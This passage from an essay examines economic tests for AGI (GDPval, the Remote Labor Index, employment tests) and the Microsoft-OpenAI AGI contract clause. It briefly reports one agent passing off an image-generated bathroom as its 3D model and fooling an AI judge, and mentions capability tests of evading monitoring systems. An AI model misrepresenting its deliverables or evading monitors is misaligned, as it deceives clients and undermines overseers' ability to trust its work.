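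Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be. Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A regulator could use the last two without defining intelligence.

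## Measuring agents by the paid work they can do

A company hiring a programmer looks at what the applicants have built, perhaps gives them a trial, and picks whoever seems likely to do the job well, without trying to establish whether they can think. Several people have proposed judging AI systems the same way, and since 2025 researchers have run large experiments comparing agents' work with work professionals were paid to do.

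### From the employment test to OpenAI's Charter

Nils Nilsson, an early American AI researcher, proposed the "employment test" in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he wrote that to pass, AI programs must be able to do "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and that the fraction of those jobs machines can do acceptably measures progress toward human-level AI. His later lecture slides list jobs he had in mind, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner. His test therefore covers physical work, which Morris and colleagues left out of their levels of AGI. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes it as more demanding than another proposed test, which requires a robot to enroll at a university and earn a degree.

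Nilsson didn't say who should judge whether work is acceptable, though an employer is the obvious choice. He also didn't say how to count jobs. A list of occupations has one entry each for astronomers and cashiers, but the United States has more than a thousand times as many cashiers. Nilsson hoped for general systems that people could teach to do any job, but thousands of separate programs that each did one job would score just as well.

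OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found that the wording had not changed since at least March 2019, although a contract with Microsoft came to depend on what "AGI" meant. The Charter's standard is higher than Nilsson's because a machine has to do the work better than people, not just acceptably. But the Charter doesn't specify which people, whether "most" refers to hours, wages or kinds of task, whether physical work counts, or who judges whether a system qualifies.

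In practice, OpenAI has judged for itself whether its models qualify as AGI. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model likely marked the onset of AGI, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). In *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the model scored 61 on a broad index of benchmarks, the same as OpenAI's previous model and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The index doesn't measure most economically valuable work, so the score doesn't refute OpenAI's statement. But checking that statement would first have required deciding what OpenAI's Charter means.

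### Making money, getting hired and learning a job

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a much simpler test in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023). An AI system would be given $100,000 and would have to turn it into $1 million on its own. ACS's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money* quotes him as saying that "we don't want to know whether the machine is intelligent as such", only whether it can have a meaningful impact on the world.

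The test needs no graders because customers judge the work by paying for it, and an agent passes if its bank balance is high enough. But the balance also reflects luck. A program that staked the whole $100,000 on a fair bet with a one-in-ten chance of winning would pass one time in ten without any business skill. An agent could also make the money by cheating its customers. Failing the test isn't very informative, since most people would fail it too.

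Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an "Economic Turing Test" in a 2025 podcast interview. An employer takes on a worker for a trial of one to three months. If the employer then decides to hire the worker, and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that job. Mann would repeat this for a basket of jobs, and said that passing for about half of them, weighted by pay, would mean that transformative AI had arrived. The hiring decision is a good measure because employers base it on everything they care about, including reliability. But Mann's version leaves open which jobs go in the basket and how many employers have to agree. It also shares a fault with Turing's game, which is that the machine has to pass for a person. An agent that returned every bug fix within four minutes would reveal that it was a machine, even though its speed would be useful in the job.

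The computer scientist Andrew Ng avoids this problem in his Turing-AGI Test, which he set out in The Batch's *New Year Special!* (2026). (He is not the Ng who defined intelligence as the ability to produce more examples of a concept.) The candidate, either a computer or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work that the candidate doesn't know about in advance. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-center operator, then give feedback while the candidate takes calls. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person, and it doesn't have to hide that it is a machine.

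Ng wants a surprise task because AI companies end up tuning their models to published tests, at least indirectly. He also thinks businesses have turned "AGI" into hype by quietly loosening its definition, which misleads chief executives about what to invest in and high-school students about what to study. He says it would be good if every system failed the test. However, he considers it reasonable to define AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and a few days in a call center can't show that a system meets that definition. He doesn't specify how many jobs a machine has to pass, how to choose the judges, or how skilled the professional should be.

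### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's own attempt to measure economically valuable work. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants and software developers, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP, and are the occupations in each sector with the highest total earnings among those done mainly on computers.

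Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and the work the professional produced. The published results come from 220 of these tasks, which typically took a professional about five hours each.

Other members of the same occupation received the request and ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as the professional's or better in 47.6 percent of comparisons. The win rate was 39.0 percent for GPT-5 and 12.5 percent for GPT-4o, released in 2024. Two equally good professionals would each beat the other about half the time, so Claude was close to equaling the professionals on these tasks.

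The grading was probably not fully blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. Graders agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time. When a second group of professionals reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they thought it should have won 23 percent of them. They most often judged its work usable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29 percent of the losing pieces bad or worse, and about 3 percent catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If that rate holds generally, nearly 2 percent of everything GPT-5 produced would have been catastrophic.

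Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying a model first. Suppose the task takes the professional H minutes, the model takes M minutes, checking its work takes R minutes, and its work is good enough with probability w. Whenever it isn't, the professional does the whole task after all. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) · H

For GPT-5, H was 404 minutes on average, R was 109, M was about 4.5 and w was 0.39. Trying GPT-5 first and redoing the task when it failed would therefore take 360 minutes on average. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as a professional but made the professional only 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o would have slowed the professional down, because its work was so rarely good enough to justify the time spent checking it. In general, trying the model first saves time only if M + R is less than w · H. This estimate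 understates the benefit by assuming that a failed attempt is worth nothing, but it also ignores the harm from a catastrophic mistake that nobody notices.

### The Remote Labor Index

In the same month, October 2025, researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which seemed to show the opposite. It measured agents on whole freelance projects. The researchers bought most of the 240 projects from people who had done them for clients through Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. The projects include building a video game, designing a ring, animating an advertisement and drawing floor plans. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

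An agent received the client's brief and files and had to produce everything the client had ordered. Three graders compared its work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most graders judged that the agent's work was acceptable and met the brief as well as the freelancer's did.

The best agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 2.1 percent and GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent. Manus would have earned $1,720 of the nearly $144,000 that clients had paid for all the projects. Many failures were obvious. Agents delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes, drew houses that changed appearance from one view to the next, and submitted files that were corrupt or empty. They did best at sound effects, logos,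 written reports and interactive charts.

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that the graders were right, because nearly every project failed. Two graders who each accepted 2.5 percent of the projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time. The examples of failures are better evidence.

### Why the same models scored so differently

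GPT-5 won 39 percent of its comparisons on GDPval but completed 1.7 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The gap widened with GPT-5.2, which equaled or beat professionals in 70.9 percent of GDPval comparisons, as OpenAI reported in December 2025. It completed only 2.5 percent of the Remote Labor Index projects.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One task from an occupation | A whole freelance project |
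| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Context | Detailed instructions, often with files | The client's brief and files |
| Graders | Members of the same occupation | Trained workers and subject experts |
| Average time to grade | Over an hour | 11 minutes |
| Graders know which work is the AI's | Not officially | Yes |
| Best result in 2025 paper | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Shorter projects alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, found that newer agents completed long projects on the Remote Labor Index about as often as short ones, or slightly more often. They still couldn't do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music, but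 they could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

Context explains some of the difference between the two studies' results. GDPval's requests often specify where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out what it needed to know. But Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to do the project.

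The graders may have contributed too. The Remote Labor Index's graders knew which work came from an AI system, which could have made them harsher, and they spent far less time on it. This could have changed the verdict on a borderline logo, but any grader would have rejected an 8-second video when the job called for 8 minutes.

The treatment of partial success matters more. Neither measurement gives credit for work that is nearly as good as the professional's. But a GDPval task usually requires a single file, whereas a freelance project may require a 3D model, several images of it and a floor plan that all have to match. Suppose each project has ten parts and an agent gets each part right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will complete only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, of the projects. To see progress that the automation rate missed, Mazeika and colleagues also had graders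 compare agents with each other. Newer models generally came closer to completing a project, even when no model completed it.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably differ most in the kind of work they include. GDPval consists mostly of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while much of the Remote Labor Index is design, video, audio and 3D modeling. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures on the Remote Labor Index to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when this meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game. The two sets of results are compatible because models in 2025 could often write a report as well as a professional but could hardly ever deliver a finished animation.

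A second professional wouldn't score 100 percent on either measurement, because graders would sometimes prefer the first professional's work. An agent's distance from 100 percent therefore exaggerates how far it is behind people.

### Results for the models of 2026

In the July 2026 update, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent of the freelance projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3 percent. The best rate had risen more than sixfold in under a year. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gave the best rate as 16.1 percent. Graders had judged only 218 of Fable 5's projects by then because US export controls had interrupted its evaluation (新智元, *AI打工大排行*, 2026).

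The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent came partly from better models and partly from a better harness. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that acted as a demanding client and sent the work back for corrections. The second agent helped because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The rise is therefore a fair measure of what people can get from the best available system, but not of how much the models alone improved.

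The same update shows why researchers still pay people to grade agents' work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate on older models matched the human graders'. But the judge was far too generous to newer models, accepting 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects when people had accepted 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a different bathroom. A judge could detect the mismatch only by opening the 3D file, and agents are still weak at operating that kind of software.

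The research group Epoch AI tested recent models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average against a list of requirements. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither of these newer models, nor any of four others, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". Epoch and OpenAI could both be right about different work, but Epoch's results also show how a model can meet most of the requirements and still not do the job.

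The choice of work can lower scores much further. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested models on difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12 percent. They think GDPval's designers were wrong to choose occupations by their share of the economy. They expect companies to pay for the most capable models only in a few fields where better answers are worth a great deal, so they think benchmarks should test those fields. This is a sensible way to track the leading models, but a poor way to find out whether AI can do most economically valuable work, because it deliberately leaves out industries such as government, real estate and insurance.

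### What the scores can tell an employer

A GDPval score measures how good a model's work is once someone has figured out what needs doing and written it down. Figuring that out and writing it down is a large part of many jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on a company's own software or on knowledge that nobody has written down. A model that won every comparison would be very useful to an accountant but might still not be able to replace her, because clients don't arrive with a complete description of their problem and all the right files.

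The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whether an agent can do a job alone, at least for work that clients already buy by the project. It doesn't measure how much an agent can help. If Fable 5 does nine-tenths of an animation and a freelancer spends an hour finishing it, the client may save a lot of money, but the agent scores zero on that project. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. These findings are evidence that clients are reorganizing work around AI, a change that an automation rate can't measure.

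An automation rate also leaves out the cost of finding out which projects the agent has completed. If Fable 5's successes are spread evenly over cheap and expensive projects, a client who tries it first and hires a freelancer whenever it fails can expect to save 15.8 percent of the freelancer's price, or about $32 on a median project of $200. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, so a run that used the whole budget would cost more than the expected saving, even before the client spent time checking the result. This would change quickly if the agent became cheaper to run or succeeded more often.

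Neither score would much help the manager decide whether to let the invoice agent work on the billing system. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end programming, the code that users don't see, because graders couldn't easily judge it in a browser. GDPval includes software developers' work, but not tasks that depend on a company's own tools. The manager would learn more by giving the agent twenty bugs his programmers have already fixed, with only the original complaints as a guide. One of the programmers could then review the agent's repairs without knowing who made them. This test would still show only how well the agent fixes bugs that someone has already reported.

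## Whether judging by economic output avoids the need for a definition

If the agent repairs eighteen of those twenty old bugs, the manager knows most of what he needs to. Suppose a programmer costs $80 an hour and takes three hours to fix a bug, while the agent costs $10 per attempt and a programmer needs half an hour to check its repair. Trying the agent first, with a programmer fixing the bugs it fails to repair, costs an average of $74 per bug instead of $240. The manager can act on that figure even if the engineer and her colleague still disagree about whether the agent thinks.

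Forecasters and regulators can do the same. Two forecasters can bet on whether an agent will complete half of the Remote Labor Index's projects by the end of 2028 and agree on who won, but they would probably argue over the result if they bet on whether AI will be "truly intelligent" by then. A health regulator can approve a program that reads X-rays because it helps doctors find more cancers, and a labor ministry can pay for retraining when the jobs in an occupation disappear. Neither has to decide whether the software understands anything. The questions about projects, cancers and jobs pass Chalmers's test for verbal disputes because people can ask and answer them without using "thinks" or "intelligent".

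Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has suggested the broadest measure of this kind, the growth rate of the world economy, which statistical offices already publish. According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, he dismissed claims to have reached AGI as benchmark hacking and said that the real test would be 10 percent growth. At 10 percent a year, an economy doubles in a little over 7 years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent, which is close to the recent rate.

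Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI have also tried to avoid defining AGI, with less success. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* reports that they want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" at that point. Until they define it, forecasters can't bet on whether they will meet the goal.

### Four terms that need defining

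The manager was asking about one job at one company, but a claim that AI has passed a threshold for the whole economy needs a definition. OpenAI's Charter sets such a threshold at highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. People can interpret most of those terms in more than one way.

Imagine an economy with 100 workers in three occupations. Sixty earn $30,000 a year, thirty earn $80,000 and ten earn $200,000, for a total of $6.2 million. An agent does better work than the people in the two higher-paid occupations but can't match the other sixty. The forty people it outperforms earn $4.4 million, so it outperforms people at 71 percent of the work if work is measured by wages, but only 40 percent if it is measured by number of workers. Whether the agent outperforms people at "most" work, and so counts as AGI, depends on which measure is used, even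 if everyone agrees about what it can do.

A second agent, which is better only at the lowest-paid occupation, gets the opposite verdicts.

| How people count "most" | Better at the two higher-paid occupations | Better at the lowest-paid occupation |
|---|---|---|
| By wages | 71% | 29% |
| By workers | 40% | 60% |
| By occupations | 67% | 33% |

Each of these ways of counting is reasonable. A finance ministry that relies on income tax has reason to count wages, and a ministry worried about unemployment has reason to count workers. Ben Mann chose to weight his basket of jobs by pay, so the first agent would pass his test and the second would fail.

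"Outperform" is just as ambiguous, and journalists who paraphrase OpenAI's definition often change it without saying so. Fortune (2025) described AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" as well as a human or better. Including "as well as" could by itself decide whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose an agent's work is better than a professional's on 25 tasks out of 100, equally good on 30 and worse on 45. The agent does as well or better on most of the tasks, but it outperforms the professional on only a quarter of them. GDPval's headline figures also count ties in the agent's favor.

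Adding "cognitive" can also change the score. If the sixty low-paid workers are cleaners and the other forty work at desks, leaving out physical work raises the first agent's score to 100 percent by every way of counting. The Reuters column instead asked when a system could be said to outperform most humans at economically valuable work, which applies "most" to the people rather than the work. An agent that does every job better than 60 percent of the people in it would meet the Reuters version. Whether it meets the Charter's depends on whether "humans" means the typical worker or the best one.

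A system can also be better in one respect and worse in another. An employer who prefers slightly worse reports that arrive in four minutes and cost a dollar would say that the agent outperforms her analysts, but the analysts would disagree because their reports are better.

The definition of "autonomous" can change the result even more. Suppose each of the forty better-paid workers has to spend an hour a day instructing the agent and checking its work. The agent does seven-eighths of their work, and does it better than they did. But if "autonomous" means that nobody has to help, the agent doesn't outperform people at any of those jobs. A company's accounts wouldn't show whether the agent needed help, because they record what the company sold, not who corrected the agent's mistakes.

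Wages are easy to look up, but they are an unreliable measure of what is "economically valuable." A father who looks after his own children adds nothing to the national wage bill, while a nanny who does the same work adds her salary. The wage bill also includes pay for work of doubtful value, such as writing spam. Reuters also asks how anyone could measure the value of an agent's work if companies hold back from using it for legal or ethical reasons.

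Someone could fill all these gaps with a longer definition. It might require a system to work without help after the first request, and to produce work that graders prefer to the median worker's, in occupations that together received more than half of US wages in 2025. Researchers could test that definition, though it is clumsy. But as with scores for intelligence, other people could fill the gaps just as reasonably and get a different answer. The manager doesn't have this problem because he can fill the gaps to suit his purpose. He wants correct invoices, his own programmers set the standard, and he knows what he pays them.

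### What a system earns and what it can do

We might learn little about intelligence even from a clear measure of economic output. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in *The Lancet*. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening by radiologists working with an AI system. Radiologists using AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, though this could be due to chance. In the interim results, radiologists using AI had done 44 percent fewer readings.

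Radiologists are scarce and well paid, and finding a cancer early can save a life, so a system like this is worth a great deal, though it can only read mammograms. Hardly anyone would call it more intelligent than a chatbot that can discuss the trial, explain the statistics and write a letter to the patient, even if the chatbot earned its maker less.

Work that takes a lot of intelligence can also pay relatively little. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is half of what the ten best-paid workers in the example earn in a year. That doesn't mean proving it takes half as much intelligence as their jobs do. The price of work depends on how hard it is, but also on how many people want it and how few can supply it.

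Prices can also fall while ability stays the same. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose a company sells a million answers at cost for $300,000. If its costs fell at that rate and it kept selling at cost, a million equally good answers would bring in about $23,000 a year later and less than $2,000 the year after that. Its customers would be better off, but anyone judging the system by its revenue would think it had become almost useless.

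The same thing can happen to a whole economy. Suppose competition from the agent cuts the price of the two higher-paid kinds of work by 90 percent, while people still buy as much of it as before. That work is now worth $440,000 a year, and the work of the lowest-paid sixty is still worth $1.8 million. By value, the agent now outperforms people at about 20 percent of the work, down from 71 percent, only because its success lowered prices. Using the old prices would keep the figure at 71 percent. Economists have to choose between old and new prices whenever they measure growth in an economy where some things, such as computers, become much cheaper. They make that choice knowingly, but the Charter doesn't mention prices.

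How much a system produces also depends on how people regulate and use it. If some countries let software clear a healthy scan by itself and others required a doctor to look at every one, the same program would save far more labor in the first group. In the Swedish trial a radiologist still read every scan, so the results measure what people and software achieved together. Companies also take time to reorganize. The economic historian Paul David described in 1990 how American factory owners at first used electric motors to turn the shafts and belts they had built for steam engines. The big gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, when owners redesigned their factories so that each machine had its own motor. An economist who judged electric motors by factory output in 1900 would have badly underestimated them.

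A model that its maker uses only internally generates no sales, so sales are a poor warning sign for a regulator worried about what the strongest models could do.

Economic value is still related to intelligence. A single agent that could do most jobs, including jobs nobody had trained it for, would have to learn quickly, plan, cope with surprises and understand what people wanted. Its success would be much stronger evidence of intelligence than a high score on any current benchmark. The evidence would come from the range of jobs rather than the money earned, because a thousand narrow programs as useful as the mammography system might be worth more in total than one agent that could do everything moderately well.

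Supporters of economic tests can reply that they never meant output to measure intelligence. They wanted to replace the question, as Turing did, with one that matters more and that people can answer. This defends Suleyman's test and GDPval well, because neither depends on what "intelligent" means. It works less well for the Charter, because OpenAI calls whatever passes its economic threshold "artificial general intelligence". Readers who hear that AGI has arrived will naturally take this as a claim about a mind, and may not realize that it is about work and wages.

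### The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI

Most disagreements about the meaning of "AGI" have no practical consequences, but for almost seven years Microsoft stood to lose valuable rights if OpenAI reached AGI.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, in return for a commercial license to OpenAI's technology and exclusive rights to supply OpenAI with cloud computing. As Willison notes, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit and had promised to make AGI benefit everyone, would keep whatever came after AGI. Reuters suggests this was probably an easy concession for Microsoft in 2019, when AGI seemed far away.

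In the same announcement, OpenAI described an AGI as a system that could master a field of study "to the world-expert level", and master more fields than any one person. The contract used a different definition, which stayed private until the agreement became an exhibit in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes that definition, which is nearly word for word the Charter's. A system that had mastered every academic subject but couldn't run a shop or look after a patient might be AGI only according to the announcement, while a tireless system that was slightly better than ordinary workers at most jobs, but a world expert in nothing, might be AGI only according to the contract.

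The contract gave Microsoft little protection against a generous reading of those words. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains that OpenAI's board could decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licenses would then end. Fortune reports that Microsoft worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

**The $100 billion threshold.** In December 2024 The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, which Willison quotes, a 2023 agreement meant that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. OpenAI had capped those investors' earnings, and in a 2019 email that GeekWire found among documents from the lawsuit, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, remarked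 that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies". According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform humans.

Defining intelligence by profit is absurd. Two companies could have equally capable models, and one could earn a tenth of the other's profit because it had more competitors. Profit would also be a poor sign of what a system could do if the system brought an end to capitalism. Willison recalls a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine in which a superintelligence solves all of humanity's problems, after which capitalism ends and nobody needs Microsoft products.

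The definition makes more sense as a contract term. Microsoft couldn't lose its license until OpenAI had systems able to pay the early investors everything they were due, which was probably the point. Microsoft also had little to worry about soon, since OpenAI didn't then expect to make an annual profit until 2029. But deciding whether a system has the *ability* to generate $100 billion requires a forecast about customers, rivals and prices, not just a record of past profits, and the two sides would have had good reasons to forecast differently.

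**The expert panel.** In October 2025, the companies signed a new agreement that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The agreement also made less depend on the panel's decision. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. But its exclusive rights and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would still end with AGI. Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

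Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put the revenue share at roughly 20 percent. For every $10 billion of OpenAI's annual revenue, then, the panel's decision was worth about $2 billion a year to one side or the other. OpenAI would gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. The Decoder pointed out that the companies had published neither the panel's criteria nor its members. A panel can reach a decision without a definition, just as a jury can decide that a driver was careless. But lawyers can guess a jury's likely verdict from the many earlier ones, whereas nobody had ever ruled on whether something was AGI.

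By then the leaders of both companies were playing down the term. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before he signed an agreement that relied on it.

On February 27, 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026).

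Amazon's deal may have been a second case in which money depended on the meaning of AGI. Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes, in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, reported beforehand that the investment might depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. GeekWire found in the official filings that two events would oblige Amazon to invest the last $35 billion: a public offering by OpenAI and a milestone that the companies had blacked out. GeekWire took Altman to be signaling that the milestone wasn't AGI, because he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." His remark doesn't quite rule out AGI, since a deal that pays out when OpenAI reaches AGI isn't one that stops. A public offering, by contrast, is easy to verify. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 and announced that it had, as InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO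 registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* (2026) reports.

On April 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its license through 2032, but the license would no longer be exclusive. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, concludes that the condition about AGI is gone. Ars Technica, in *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), and Willison read the announcement the same way. The companies didn't disclose the cap, but PitchBook, in a note for investors titled *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), estimates it at $38 billion and expects OpenAI to reach it around 2028. At Microsoft's 20 percent share, that cap corresponds to $190 billion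 in revenue.

| Agreement | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What ended with AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Microsoft's license |
| 2023, as reported | Also the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI | Microsoft's license |
| October 2025 | Not made public | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusive rights, revenue share and access to research methods |
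| April 2026 | No longer needed | Nobody | Nothing that the companies have announced |

Companies in other industries have made similar changes. Reuters compares the AGI clause to early catastrophe bonds, whose buyers agreed to lose their money if a disaster struck. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what the bond covered. Such bonds now often depend on something easy to observe, like wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of biotech companies likewise promise extra payments that depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date, rather than on whether the drug is good.

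A trigger that is easy to observe may miss what the parties cared about. For example, the wind can be strong at the weather station while the insured houses are fine. Microsoft and OpenAI's trigger is even less connected to what they cared about, because a date in 2030 doesn't track what AI can do at all. The original clause was supposed to keep the most powerful technology out of ordinary commercial hands. The companies stopped making their contract depend on that technology, without finding a better way to recognize it.

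Nobody ever applied the definition, so we can't conclude that it failed. OpenAI never formally declared AGI under the contract, and the panel never issued a verdict. The trial, which was about whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, didn't test the definition either. The Information reports that the judge told the jury "this isn't a technical case" and that AGI, though always in the background, hardly came up directly.

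The companies also had reasons for changing the terms that had nothing to do with how hard it is to define "most". Foley points out that OpenAI had already made cloud computing deals with Amazon and Google, so Microsoft was partly agreeing to what was already happening. One of her fellow analysts thought the amendment would help with regulators who worried that Microsoft was locking customers in, and another thought Microsoft wanted to depend less on OpenAI.

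Still, two companies with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake first added a number, then a panel, and then dropped the condition. That order suggests the vague wording became a problem as AGI began to look possible, because by then each side knew which reading it wanted. While AGI seemed remote, the wording did no visible harm, and it may even have helped them reach a deal in 2019 by putting off an argument. A definition of AGI in a forecast or a research paper faces less pressure, since a fifth of a company's revenue doesn't usually depend on whether it counts workers or wages.

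In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra likely marked the start of AGI. If its board had formally determined the same thing a year earlier, Microsoft's licenses would have ended. Under the amended agreement, OpenAI still owes Microsoft the same percentage.

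## How researchers, companies and the public use the words

Microsoft and OpenAI could stop relying on the term "AGI" by amending a contract, but nobody can do that with "thinks" and "intelligent", which pollsters ask about, companies put on buttons and researchers put in titles. Turing thought it absurd to use a poll to settle whether machines think. But polls can help check his forecast that by 2000 people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object.

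### What researchers say

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. It was carried out in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and covers 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field, about 5 percent of everyone who qualified. Of those who took a side, 51 percent agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The respondents also guessed how many would agree, and their guesses averaged 49 percent, so they knew how divided they were. Agreement rose to 67 percent for a model that also had access to images or other data. Agreement about the text-only model varied a good deal between groups, with 61 percent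 of researchers in the United States agreeing and 31 percent of those in Europe.

Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should use it. Many respondents complained that this made the questions harder, but only 3 to 5 percent rejected any of the questions about understanding as ill-posed. Most researchers were therefore willing to apply the word without an agreed definition, as the speakers on the BBC had been.

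The even split may have come partly from people using the word differently. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer cite the survey in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) as a sign of how sharply the field was divided. In Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 Really Understand What We're Saying?* (2023), Krakauer separates two senses of "understand". Someone who passes him a spoon when he asks for one understands him in the sense that the two of them have coordinated. A student who learns calculus and then uses it on an unfamiliar problem understands in a more demanding sense. Krakauer thought GPT-4 understood people in the first sense but probably not in the second. Models have since applied mathematical methods to problems that nobody had solved, so they now seem to meet his second description too, though he also thought human understanding draws on bodily experience.

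*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers in fields such as NLP, machine learning and neuroscience between November 2024 and January 2025. When asked "Do you agree that current LLM-based systems are intelligent?", 29 percent agreed and 71 percent disagreed. About 40 percent agreed that future systems based on similar technology would be intelligent.

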